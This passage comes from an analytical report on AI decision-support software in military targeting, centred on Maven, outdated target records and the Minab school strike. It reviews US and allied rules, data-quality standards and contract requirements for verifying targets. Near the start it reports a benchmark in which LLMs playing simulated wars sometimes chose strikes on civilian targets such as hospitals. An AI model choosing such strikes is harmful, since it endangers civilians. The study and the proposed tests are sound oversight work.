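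The closest published work is a benchmark of legal risk in simulated wars. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model played six invented countries in an air conflict for 14 turns, choosing three actions per country each turn from a list of 30. Half of these actions were strikes, with five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as a bridge or a power plant, and five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Each model ran 30 simulations, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

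LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target at least once in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in about a sixth. On average they chose 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90 civilian strikes per simulation, though only the difference between LLaMA and Gemini was statistically significant. A full simulation has 252 choices, so even LLaMA chose a civilian target less than 2 percent of the time. Dual-use strikes were far more common, at around 15 to 17 per simulation for every model. The models also chose more harmful strikes as the conflict went on, with expected civilian deaths per dual-use or civilian strike rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

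Drinkall cautions that the casualty values are rough averages from past attacks and that a list with so many strikes on it may have encouraged aggression. The study also has no human players for comparison, so it can't show whether officers would have done better.

The benchmark has a bigger limitation as a test of checking records, because it lists the hospital as a hospital. The site at Minab was labeled a naval facility. A model that refused every strike on a hospital could still approve one on the invented depot, because nothing in the record shows that patients are there.

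All three models are now several generations old. Newer ones can work through much longer tasks, which should help with searching for a school, but greater ability doesn't by itself make a model more cautious about strikes. No rerun of the benchmark seems to be public. Drinkall also didn't test Claude, the model Maven used in the Iran war. CSIS reports that the Pentagon has since fallen out with Claude's maker, Anthropic, and that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks. The three models tested behaved quite differently under the same instructions, so a good result for one wouldn't carry over to its replacement.

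### What happened in Somalia after Maven arrived

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published a comparison of civilian harm before and after an early use of the technology. According to Manson, Maven's software reached a base used by US special forces in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes for the two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny gives the counts, and the last row follows from them:

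| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The Intercept published the article under the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The headline is true but suggests more than the study's claim, which is that there is no evidence that the technology reduced harm. Shabibi also names other causes and accepts that the role of AI is almost impossible to establish, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but the reply, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, contains no figures.

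Most of the rise in deaths came from the increase in strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the extra strikes account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher rate for 19. The higher rate may be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and slightly more than one in five of 153 is about 32. If the underlying rate had not changed, a gap at least that wide would occur about a quarter of the time.

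The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement for near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that the Pentagon let lower-ranking commanders authorise strikes. US forces carried out 63 airstrikes in Somalia in 2019, compared with 48 in all eight years of the Obama presidency, according to a count in Common Dreams.

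Looser rules alone could explain both the extra strikes and a higher death rate. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation of 884 air operations that linked civilian casualties to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm commanders may accept. The dates make it harder to separate the effects of the rules from those of the software. The designation came nine months before Maven arrived, so part of the "before" period was already under the new rules. The operators also disconnected the software at first, so some strikes in the "after" period must have gone ahead without it.

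The records have problems too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* notes that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the data from before 2019, so some of the increase could reflect a change in who was counting. The same page gives a minimum of 91 civilians killed by declared or likely US actions over almost 19 years, fewer than the study's count of 104 in four years. The study probably uses a wider category, since it covers *alleged* strikes, some of which other forces may have carried out.

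The Somalia figures are weak evidence that Maven made strikes more dangerous for civilians, but they can fairly be cited against the claim that it had already made strikes safer, which has even less evidence to support it. Maven may still have contributed to the number of strikes, since one of its aims was to find more targets.

### What would a fair field test look like?

The Pentagon could have learned much more in Somalia if it had given Maven to some units a few months before others and logged which strikes used it. The rules and the tempo would have changed for both groups, so the difference in their results would have been a reasonable estimate of the software's effect.

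Software that checks old records can be tested in peacetime. The United States and its allies have closed many bases and depots, and some of those sites are now schools, clinics or warehouses. Testers could write target records describing these sites as they were before they closed, mix in records of sites still in military use, and use the software to find the records that are now wrong. They could get the right answers from public documents or a visit. They would have to keep those answers from the company that built the software, and include sites in snow, desert and crowded towns, because Maven once did badly in unfamiliar conditions.

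The test set must contain enough wrong records to measure the catch rate precisely. A detector that finds 61 of 68 wrong records has a measured catch rate of 90 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to 95 percent. To get within about three points either way, the testers need around 380 wrong records. A random sample would have to include about 5,600 old records to contain that many, so it makes sense to seek out converted sites. At least a third of these sites should be places where only the use changed, and the testers should report the results for those separately.

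The test must also include staff, because the detector only helps if people respond sensibly to it. The testers could assign files at random to staff with their existing tools and staff with the detector. Some would get half an hour per file and others four minutes, as on the first day of a campaign. The testers would then compare how many wrong records each group approves per 1,000 and how many correct ones it holds up. Files that the detector wrongly passed are especially useful. If staff with the detector approve nearly all of these while the other group catches a few, the staff with the detector are trusting it too much.

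The testers should also set the pass mark in advance. A sensible one would be that, at the faster pace, staff with the detector approve clearly fewer wrong records than staff without it, including records of sites that look unchanged from above. The testers should then repeat the comparison but let the staff choose how many targets to process, to see whether they spend the saved time on checking or on adding targets.

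The 18th Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises are one possible setting for a test, since the staff and the software are already there. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how soldiers and technology companies developed the Maven Smart System together in these exercises. People shouldn't grade a system they built, so someone from outside has to hold the correct answers. An exercise is also calmer than a war, and officers who know that nobody will die may check either more carefully or less carefully than they would under pressure.

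Testers can't run the same comparison during a war, because if the detector flags a possible school, someone has to tell the officer who is about to approve the strike. They can still check the records the detector passes. In the example, staff could pick 300 of the 892 passed records at random and examine each by hand, with a new image and a search of local listings. If the detector catches 90 percent of all errors, about two of the 300 will be wrong. If it catches only the visible errors, about 12 will be wrong, and the command should stop relying on it for sites that nobody has examined. The work would take 150 hours, or one day for 19 people.

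## What do procurement rules and engineering standards already require?

The Pentagon has had written rules on autonomous weapons since 2012, but they largely leave out software that only manages target lists. The rules that do cover such software are general, voluntary or both. No published rule seems to require Maven to reject a target if nobody has looked at the building for ten years.

How a rule applies to a contractor depends on its source. A Pentagon directive binds the Defense Department, which then has to write the duty into its contracts. An engineering standard usually binds a contractor only if the contract cites it. International declarations of principle are not enforceable in court, though a government can order its own staff to follow them.

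### What Directive 3000.09 requires of weapons

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the first version to November 2012. The directive binds every part of the department, including the combatant commands, but it isn't a statute, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress.

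It covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only what an operator has selected. Both must undergo "rigorous" software verification and validation, in the engineering sense, and realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. The tests should give enough confidence that a weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended and, if it can't, will break off or ask the operator. If engineers later change the software, testers must confirm that critical safety features still work. These requirements also apply to fast-track purchases.

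Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before forces use them. At the second review, the officials must verify that a monitoring regime covers changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could contribute to failures. The directive has no more direct rule about old data. For the drone that hunts radar signals, this monitoring should reveal when the signal library no longer matches the radars in the area.

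The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles and aircraft. The Patriot batteries that shot down friendly jets in 2003 would probably qualify for that second exemption, but they would still need testing.

### Would the directive cover Maven?

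The directive may cover Maven, even though Maven doesn't fire weapons. It excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system lists functions very much like Maven's, such as identifying potential targets, cueing them to operators and prioritising selected ones. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system broadly, as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, services and people needed to use them. A lawyer could therefore argue that targeting software is part of a Tomahawk's related equipment.

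One could reply that a Tomahawk doesn't need Maven, because a crew can launch it with coordinates from any source, including a paper map. This narrower reading seems to prevail in practice. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* observes that people still apply the category to the drone or munition and overlook the software that directs it.

Classifying Maven as a semi-autonomous system wouldn't help much, because it would then need testing but not the senior review, where the rule on data inputs applies. The tests are meant to prevent an "unintended engagement", which the directive defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". At Minab, the officers apparently intended to hit the building that the missiles struck, so on a literal reading the engagement was intended. It was unintended only if the definition also covers what the officers believed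 the building to be.

The directive's definition of a failure has a similar gap. A system fails if it can't perform "as intended or designed", but a program not designed to check a record's age performs as designed when it passes an old one. The definition includes faulty human-machine interaction as a possible cause of failure. That might cover the case of the Central Command staff who expected warnings that Maven didn't give, if someone could show that the designers had intended Maven to give them.

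CSIS wants to extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It is mainly concerned that the United States is falling behind Russia and Ukraine, and the proposal isn't meant to protect civilians. The wider definition wouldn't cover Maven as US officials describe its use in Iran, because a person approved each target. That practice may change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the doctrine revised in April describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them.

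Extending the weapons rules to target lists could also produce the wrong tests. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulators should name the exact type of system they mean, because a criticism of one type often doesn't apply to another. It treats software that recommends targets separately from weapons. This distinction is useful for testing because a range with decoy tanks can show whether a drone recognises a tank, but not whether a database lists a school as a naval building.

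### The revision that was due in September

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). In July, an article in Just Security described the update as pending and recommended tightening the directive's definitions instead of rewriting it entirely, because people routinely confuse the existing categories. No revised directive seems to have been published by early December.

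The delay leaves room to include decision-support software, but the debate in Washington has been mostly about weapons. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* frames the question as whether the government has adequate guardrails for dropping bombs with AI. In a letter about the directive, Senator Gallego (2026) asked which safeguards protect civilians in host countries from autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and how the Pentagon would stop enemies from manipulating such weapons to harm civilians. Both questions are about weapons, so the Pentagon could answer them fully without mentioning a target database.

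### How the safety standard grades software

Directive 3000.09 requires weapon developers to apply MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard for system safety issued in 2012. Engineers list hazards, rate how severe and how likely each one is, and then reduce the risk or have someone with enough authority accept it. For software, they replace the usual estimate of likelihood with a grade for how much control the program has over the hazard. These are the grades, with the work the standard requires when the worst outcome is a death:

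| Category | What the software does | Required work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware and leaves no chance to intervene in time | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards to act, or displays information that needs immediate action | Same as category 1 |
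| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | Analyse requirements, architecture and design, and run in-depth safety tests |
| 4. Influential | Gives safety-related information to people who decide | Analyse requirements and architecture, and run in-depth safety tests |
| 5. No safety impact | None of these | No safety-specific work |

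A target-list program fits most naturally into category 4, because it informs an officer who then decides. An engineer could argue for category 3, since few decisions are more critical than a strike. But category 3 assumes several independent safeguards, and reviewers who all rely on the same database aren't independent.

Even category 4 could have exposed the gap that mattered at Minab, because engineers analysing the requirements must check how the specification addresses each listed hazard. One hazard might be an attack on a civilian building caused by an out-of-date target record. If the specification did not address the age of records, the engineers would have to add a requirement or get a named official to accept the risk.

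This depends on someone putting the hazard on the list. The standard deals with mishaps, which it defines as events that result in *unintentional* death, injury or damage. Safety engineers usually think of accidents such as a missile exploding in its launch tube. A strike on the wrong target should count too, because nobody who believed the building was naval intended to kill schoolchildren. But a contractor could argue that a strike which hits its aimpoint is intentional, so a wrong target is a matter for intelligence staff. The standard doesn't settle the point, and the contractor has an incentive to choose the reading that means less work.

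A target-list program might also never go through this process, because the directive applies the standard to weapons. Other software has to meet it only if the contract or another policy requires it. It isn't publicly known whether Maven's contract does.

### AI principles and the push for speed

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for its AI, which should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A 2022 strategy explained how to put them into practice. The principles apply to all of the department's AI, including any used in target-list programs. Traceable AI should have auditable data sources, and reliable AI should be tested within well-defined uses throughout its life. The principles set no limit on the age of data and no acceptable error rate, so a tester can't fail a system under them until someone writes a more exact requirement.

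The directive incorporates the principles for weapons, and Lyngaas reported in May 2026 that it was still in effect. The rules for decision-support software are less clear. Lyngaas found that the law holds commanders responsible but sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process the military may use AI.

In his AI strategy memorandum of January 2026, Hegseth pushed for speed, judging the risk of moving too slowly to be greater than the risk of AI that is imperfectly aligned with its users' aims. The memorandum listed testing and certification among the areas where the Pentagon should remove obstacles, and set up a board that could waive requirements not fixed by statute. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the memorandum also required vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models and implied that the Pentagon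 would reassess earlier restraints. The "any lawful use" clause has little effect on old records, because it stops vendors from forbidding lawful uses but doesn't limit the checks the Pentagon can order.

The White House memorandum of June requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to test AI systems to assure their confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability. A ten-year-old target record can pass through a system that meets all five standards. Nobody has leaked or altered the record, and the database delivers it promptly to every connected program. The memorandum defines reliability as performing "as required", so whether using the old record counts as a reliability failure depends on what the system's requirements specify.

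The defence secretary and the intelligence chief had to submit standard test methods for White House review by early October. These could provide more detail and may cover data quality, but the memorandum contains no commitment to publish them, and parts may be classified.

The same memorandum rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. A framework issued with the earlier memorandum had barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people. Few US documents had dealt so directly with software that informs a strike without carrying it out.

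Procurement rules have changed in the same direction. Blank (2025), a commentator who favours the change, describes a November 2025 overhaul that made speed of delivery the top priority and required the department to prefer off-the-shelf products. Congress wrote the changes into law the next month. Off-the-shelf products have the functions their other customers wanted, and few of those customers would need to know whether a barracks has become a school. The Pentagon therefore has to request that check specifically, which it can do and still buy quickly.

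### Checking the code, and the cuts to the testing office

MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a Pentagon instruction, in force since 8 September, that requires developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified input. They must review it for logical errors and safety problems as strictly as code written by hand. A person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and the team must record which models and significant datasets it used. These rules presumably apply to much of the department's targeting software, but as reported they cover only the code, not the target records it processes.

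Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to judge independently whether equipment works in realistic conditions. It is the office that might notice when software runs correctly but relies on wrong records. Under Directive 3000.09, it approves operational test plans for major weapons and sets standards for collecting data after forces begin using them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 people to 46, arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere in the department. Some of its work may overlap with that of the armed services' own testers, but those testers belong to the organisations that want the equipment.

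The Senate's defence policy bill could weaken that independence further for autonomous systems. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that section 917 would authorise a new command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational testing. The command would have good reason to learn about faults in the systems it depends on, but also to declare those systems ready. Section 917 is only in the Senate version, and because it is about autonomous systems, it probably wouldn't decide who tests a target database.

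### Rules outside the United States

Britain's JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's rulebook on dependable AI, has a wider scope than Directive 3000.09. It covers AI across defence, including decision support, and requires teams to manage safety, quality and security from design to use. Its directive part is mandatory for ministry staff and applies to suppliers through their contracts. The Cove, citing the version of 13 November 2024, quotes its description of the human role as "appropriate human oversight".

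A British version of Maven would therefore need assurance even though it does not fire weapons. The wrong label for Minab came from a database, and a database with no AI in it might not need assurance. The assurance duty is also general, so the team must decide for itself whether to test for the risk of outdated records.

NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, are close to the American ones. They call for appropriate judgement and care, clear human responsibility, traceability, and testing throughout a system's life. The principles apply to decision-support software that uses AI, including the Maven software NATO has bought, but they are political commitments that no court enforces.

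The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, is not binding. The State Department said at the time that military AI includes decision-support systems as well as weapons. Endorsing states agree that they should test AI rigorously within well-defined uses, keep its data sources auditable, and train its users to reduce the risk of automation bias. Such training might help an officer who places too much trust in a targeting system such as Maven, but the officer would still need to see when someone last observed the target.

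The Cove also notes that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. They made the statement in UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, so it has little bearing on a target list that a person approves.

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies them. Some rules that would suit targeting systems therefore don't apply to them. For high-risk civilian systems, the Act requires human overseers to be aware of automation bias, and organisations that use the systems must ensure that the input data they control is relevant to the purpose. Once those duties take effect, a European employer that screens job applicants with AI will have a clearer legal duty to check its input data than an army that uses AI to rank targets. Governments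 excluded defence mainly because it is a national responsibility, which is a reasonable ground for keeping it out of an EU market law but doesn't explain why so few of them have published an equivalent rule of their own.

### What civil standards say about old data

Civilian engineers have had a term for this problem, "currentness", since at least 2008. ISO/IEC 25012, an international standard for data quality, lists it among 15 characteristics of good data and defines it as the degree to which data has attributes "of the right age in a specific context of use".

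The definition fits target records well because how old a record can be depends on its use. A 2018 photograph of the invented depot is fine for a history of the army's logistics, but much too old for a strike in June 2025. The standard leaves the maximum age to the buyer, so a contract that only demanded data "in accordance with ISO/IEC 25012" would not rule out the depot record. Adding a limit of 37 days since the last observation would.

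Some of the other characteristics give less protection than their names suggest. Credibility means that users regard the data as true and believable, so a wrong record with three sources and a "high" confidence rating could score well. Consistency means that data doesn't contradict itself or related data. Someone who compared the depot record with a health ministry directory would find a contradiction, but three copies of the same mistake are consistent with each other. The standard therefore has no equivalent of independent confirmation.

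The newer ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for analytics and machine learning. Its parts address terms, measures (including currentness), management, processes and governance. The series is most obviously useful for the images that train a recognition model, but it could also apply to a program that ranks targets, since ranking is a form of analytics. Both standards are voluntary, and Directive 3000.09 mentions neither.

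Flagging old observations is unlikely to be technically difficult. Wood and colleagues report Palantir's claim that another of its products, MetaConstellation, can automatically notify users when conditions they set are met. A limit on an observation's age is a simple condition of that kind, provided the observation date was kept when the data was transferred from the original database.

### The defence bills for fiscal 2027

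Congress can make any of this binding through the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defence policy. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version on 22 July, after a Senate vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two texts in mid-October, when the Senate version was still the one from its Armed Services Committee. The separate bill that provides the money was still a draft on 15 November, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's text (2026). No agreed final version of the policy bill seems to have appeared by early December.

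Both chambers of Congress want to see the Pentagon's report on its Minab investigation. The Straits Times reports that the House provision would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. This deadline is weak because the 30 days don't begin while the Pentagon calls the investigation unfinished. Yet the AP's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) reported in June that the investigation was believed to have ended in May.

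The Senate text doesn't depend on that date. It would limit Hegseth's office to 25 percent of its travel money until he hands over "unredacted civilian harm investigations", with all relevant supporting documents. Military Times' *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (2026) says the demand covers Minab and three strikes in Yemen in 2025. The supporting documents could matter more than the report, because they might include the target folder and the warnings that officers reportedly saw.

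Copp and Robertson report in *Senate targets Hegseth’s travel in standoff over apparent Iran school attack* that the House would withhold only 25 percent of the travel money. They add that a similar House measure became law last year and that it was unclear how close Hegseth had come to the limit. If he never reached it, the threat had little force. Both chambers would reportedly send the findings to lawmakers and not to the public.

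The House bill would set up a programme to report, track and fix incidents and vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's AI systems, from development to use. This could help engineers find a fault that affects thousands of target records, but only if staff recognise it as an AI problem. If the Pentagon attributed the Minab strike to a bad database entry, for example, staff might not report it to the programme.

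The Senate committee approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Ramming Chappell (2026) welcomed Congress's steps but judged that important gaps remained in civilian protection. None of the provisions described in the published coverage would limit how old target records can be or make software hold a target until someone had looked at it.

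The Pentagon still appears to have a general policy on civilian harm. The Department of Defense's *DTM-26-001* (2026), a June memo, lists the December 2023 instruction on civilian harm mitigation among its references, which suggests that the instruction had not been cancelled. Most of the specialist staff are gone, so few people are left to carry it out.

### Which of the nine checks do the rules cover?

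The table compares the nine checks with the closest instruments. The last column covers what the software itself must do, since doctrine and the law of war place duties on staff. MIL-STD-882E is left out because it names none of the checks, though it could require any of them if engineers listed the matching hazard. JSP 936 is also too general to match to individual checks. Independent confirmation is the only check with no counterpart in any column.

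| Check | Directive 3000.09 (weapons only) | US and NATO AI principles | ISO/IEC 25012 (voluntary) | Demanded of target-list software? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Source and authenticity | Auditable data sources | Auditable data sources | Traceability and credibility | Partly, if it uses AI |
| 2. Location | Attack stays within the intended area | None | Accuracy | No |
| 3. Identity and function | Tests against unintended engagements | None | Accuracy | No |
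| 4. Currency | Monitoring of data inputs, for weapons that need senior review | None | Currentness, with no age limit | No |
| 5. Independent confirmation | None | None | None | No |
| 6. No-strike lists and open sources | None | None | Consistency with related data | No |
| 7. Civilian presence | Design accounts for risks to non-targets, for weapons that need senior review | None | None | No |
| 8. Last look and abort | Weapon breaks off or asks the operator if it can't stay within its limits | People can switch the system off | None | No, since switching off the software doesn't stop a missile |
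| 9. Reassessment | Monitoring of the weapon after it enters service, but not of each target | System can detect unintended consequences | None | No specific check after a strike |

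## How could verification be written into contracts and specifications?

Suppose an army buys a targeting program under a contract with two clauses about data. The supplier "shall connect the system to the government's authoritative databases", and the government "is responsible for the accuracy of the data it supplies". The company's lawyers conclude that the army is responsible for old records. The officers who will use the program never see the contract. They have watched a demonstration in which the software merged a hundred feeds into one clean map, so they assume it would also flag a ten-year-old record. Nobody checks the age of the records, even though both sides comply with the contract.

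Maven seems to have had the same gap, since some Central Command staff expected warnings about stale intelligence and Palantir says finding stale intelligence wasn't the company's job. The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026) quotes Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's UK and European business, as saying customers "are in full operational control of that software". He was answering fears that Washington could switch off NATO's copy of Maven, not a question about data, but a customer in full control also has to notice when a check is missing. The Pentagon is well placed to demand that check, given that Livingstone puts its Maven contract at $1.3 billion.

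### One owner for every check

A specification sets out what a product must do. For a targeting system, it should make one party answerable for each of the nine checks: the software, the data owner (in the US, usually the Defense Intelligence Agency or a combatant command) or a named officer. One possible division looks like this:

| Check | Who answers for it | What the others must provide |
|---|---|---|
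| 1. Source and authenticity | Data owner | Software keeps the origin attached to every item |
| 2. Location | Data owner | Software rejects an aimpoint if its margin of error crosses the building's outline |
| 3. Identity and function | Named officer | Data owner supplies a recent image, and software shows it without the label first |
| 4. Currency | Software | Data owner supplies observation dates, and the command sets the limits |
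| 5. Independent confirmation | Software | Data owner records where each item came from |
| 6. No-strike lists and open sources | Software | Data owner maintains the list, and a named officer resolves conflicts |
| 7. Civilian presence | Named officer | Data owner supplies opening hours and patterns of movement |
| 8. Last look and abort | Named officer on duty during the attack | Software shows a fresh image and tests the link |
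| 9. Reassessment | Named officer | Software finds other records with the same fault |

A contract with Palantir can't bind an intelligence agency or a colonel, so the same table has to appear in the contract, in an agreement between the command and the agency that owns the data, and in the commander's standing orders. The command shouldn't accept the system if any row has no name beside it.

The contract could also require a start screen that lists the checks the software does not perform, so that users know its limits. Before accepting the system, the army could ask 50 users whether it checks the age of a record. If 30 of them answer wrongly, the army would discover the misunderstanding before using the system in a war.

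Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose registering every AI system and data asset to an identified legal person and attaching machine-readable contract terms, which a computer would evaluate each time the system acts. A target database would then have a registered owner, and software could apply a contractual age limit to its records. Registration would establish who is responsible for a bad record, but the owner would still need another way to learn that a depot has become a clinic. The proposal is untried on this scale, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions.

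### An age limit that a tester can fail

Engineers use the word "shall" for a binding requirement, and a good requirement is one that a product can fail. "The system shall support data quality" isn't. A program with a spelling checker supports data quality. A testable requirement for currency could read:

> The system shall not release a target record for approval unless the record contains an observation date and the time from that date to the planned attack is within the limit for that type of site.

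To check whether an observation is recent enough to support a strike, the software needs six data fields: the observation date, the edit date (stored separately), the image or report behind the observation, the name of the person who examined it, the type of site and the planned time of attack. The age limits for each type of site should be kept in a table that the command can change with a signature. The limits can then be updated without rewriting the code if, for example, analysts learn that warehouses change hands more often than expected.

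If a record fails the check, the system holds it, displays the reason and requests a new observation. Only the officer with override authority can release held records, and only one at a time. If the attack is delayed by two weeks, the software has to run the check again.

For the acceptance test, the buyer enters records one day inside the age limit and one day outside it, along with records that have an empty date, a future date, or a recent spelling correction but an image from 2018. The system must hold every bad record and release every good one. The tester should also try entering today's date without attaching an image, because a tired clerk will eventually do the same.

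### Comparing the target with the no-strike list

A vague contract might ask that the system "shall integrate with the no-strike list". The supplier could satisfy that with a map layer that users can switch on, and a planner in a hurry might leave it off. This version is harder to satisfy cheaply:

> In the 24 hours before release, the system shall compare every building within the aimpoint's margin of error with the current no-strike list and the approved public sources. It shall hold the record if it finds a protected or civilian site or cannot complete the comparison.

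The data fields are the aimpoint, its margin of error, the building outlines, the version and date of the list, the date of the area's last survey for protected sites, and the result of each search. If the system finds a conflict, it sends the record to the named officer with both entries side by side. If nobody has surveyed the area, the comparison counts as incomplete.

The test should reproduce errors that happen in practice. The buyer includes a school whose name has three spellings in Latin letters, a clinic whose listed position is 80 metres off, and a hospital added to the list of protected sites that morning. Halfway through, a tester disconnects the server that holds the list. The software fails if it keeps running and reports "no match".

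### Making sure that two sources are really two

Sales material tends to describe combined sources as a benefit in itself, and a contract can easily repeat the phrase: "The system shall fuse multiple sources to increase confidence." Three copies of one satellite report would satisfy it. A requirement for independent sources could read:

> The system shall count items that derive from the same original observation as one source. It shall hold any record whose military function is not supported by at least two sources.

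Every item then needs an identifier for its original observation, a list of the documents its author relied on, and the names of the collector and the analyst. Items of unknown origin are not counted. If a record fails the check, the system holds it and shows the reviewer which items share an origin.

Testers can turn one report into a map label, a paraphrased summary and a translation, then submit all three. The system should count them as one source. Testers should also submit two independent reports, because a system that always counts one source would otherwise pass.

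This requirement will be the hardest to meet. Software can trace a report's origin only if somebody recorded it, and for many old records probably nobody did. If a command turned the check on tomorrow, most of its target list might be put on hold. The command could apply the check first to new records and to the targets it is most likely to attack. But dropping the requirement would be a mistake, because the software could again count the depot's one satellite report as three separate reports.

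### Planting wrong records in the test

How many planted errors does a buyer need? If a system misses a share *m* of wrong records, the chance that it catches all *n* planted ones is:

(1 − m)^n

If a system misses exactly 1 percent of errors of a given kind, its chance of catching every error in a test falls below 5 percent once the test includes 299 records with such errors. So if a system catches all of about 300, the buyer can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent of errors of that kind.

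The rule of no misses is hard on a good supplier. A system that misses only one error in 1,000 would still fail about a quarter of the time. A larger test can allow a miss or two and give the buyer the same assurance:

| Misses allowed | Wrong records needed | Chance that a system missing 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

The contract has to specify in advance which row of the table applies and limit the number of attempts. A system that misses 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing the first version of the test, but a 40 percent chance of passing at least once if the supplier can try ten times with new records.

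The test needs 300 planted errors of each kind. If the tester plants only 100 old dates, 100 unlisted schools and 100 copied sources, and the system catches them all, the buyer has shown only that it misses fewer than about 3 percent of each kind. The test also needs correct records, because a system that holds every record would catch every error. A sensible contract might allow the system to hold no more than 50 of 1,000 correct records.

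For the currency check, the variety of test cases matters more than their number. A program that compares two dates will treat 300 ordinary old dates the same way, so the buyer learns nothing after the first. Twenty awkward dates are a better test. Using 300 cases makes more sense for testing whether a system can match names on a map or recognise a school in a photograph, because each case is a little different.

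The biggest weakness of testing with planted errors is that real errors may differ from them. Suppose nine in ten real errors resemble the planted records and the system catches them all, but the tenth is a clinic with no sign outside and no online listing, which it always misses. The system would pass the test perfectly and still miss 10 percent of real errors, ten times the limit. Planted records based on closed American bases would have this problem in Iran, where addresses are in Persian and the army deliberately hides things.

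Testers can reduce the gap by making the planted errors progressively harder to detect. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva take a similar approach to fake media, putting 12,000 AI-generated items through six sets of alterations to produce 72,000 test samples. They also describe five levels of adversary, from someone who regenerates a file to an insider who forges its signed history. For target records, the levels might run from ordinary neglect through camouflage to an enemy who plants false listings. Every error that staff later find in real use should go into the next test.

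### What aviation does with data that expires

Airliners navigate using databases of runways, beacons and routes, which also go out of date. Under an international schedule, countries publish changes that take effect on fixed dates 28 days apart. Data companies issue a new navigation database for each cycle, with an expiry date. Notices to pilots cover urgent changes between cycles.

The standard for processing this data is DO-200B, published in 2015 by RTCA, a US aviation standards body. It covers each step from receiving the data to loading it into an aircraft. The companies involved must agree on requirements for accuracy, resolution, completeness, timeliness, traceability and format, and on how much assurance the data needs given the possible consequences of an error. They also need a procedure for handling errors that users report. Regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration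 formally accept companies that comply.

Aviation has a version of the formal override. US rules can let an airline fly with an expired database if the crew checks the route against current charts and confirms that the ground beacons are working. The crew has to replace the update with another check, which is more than officers apparently had to do before Minab.

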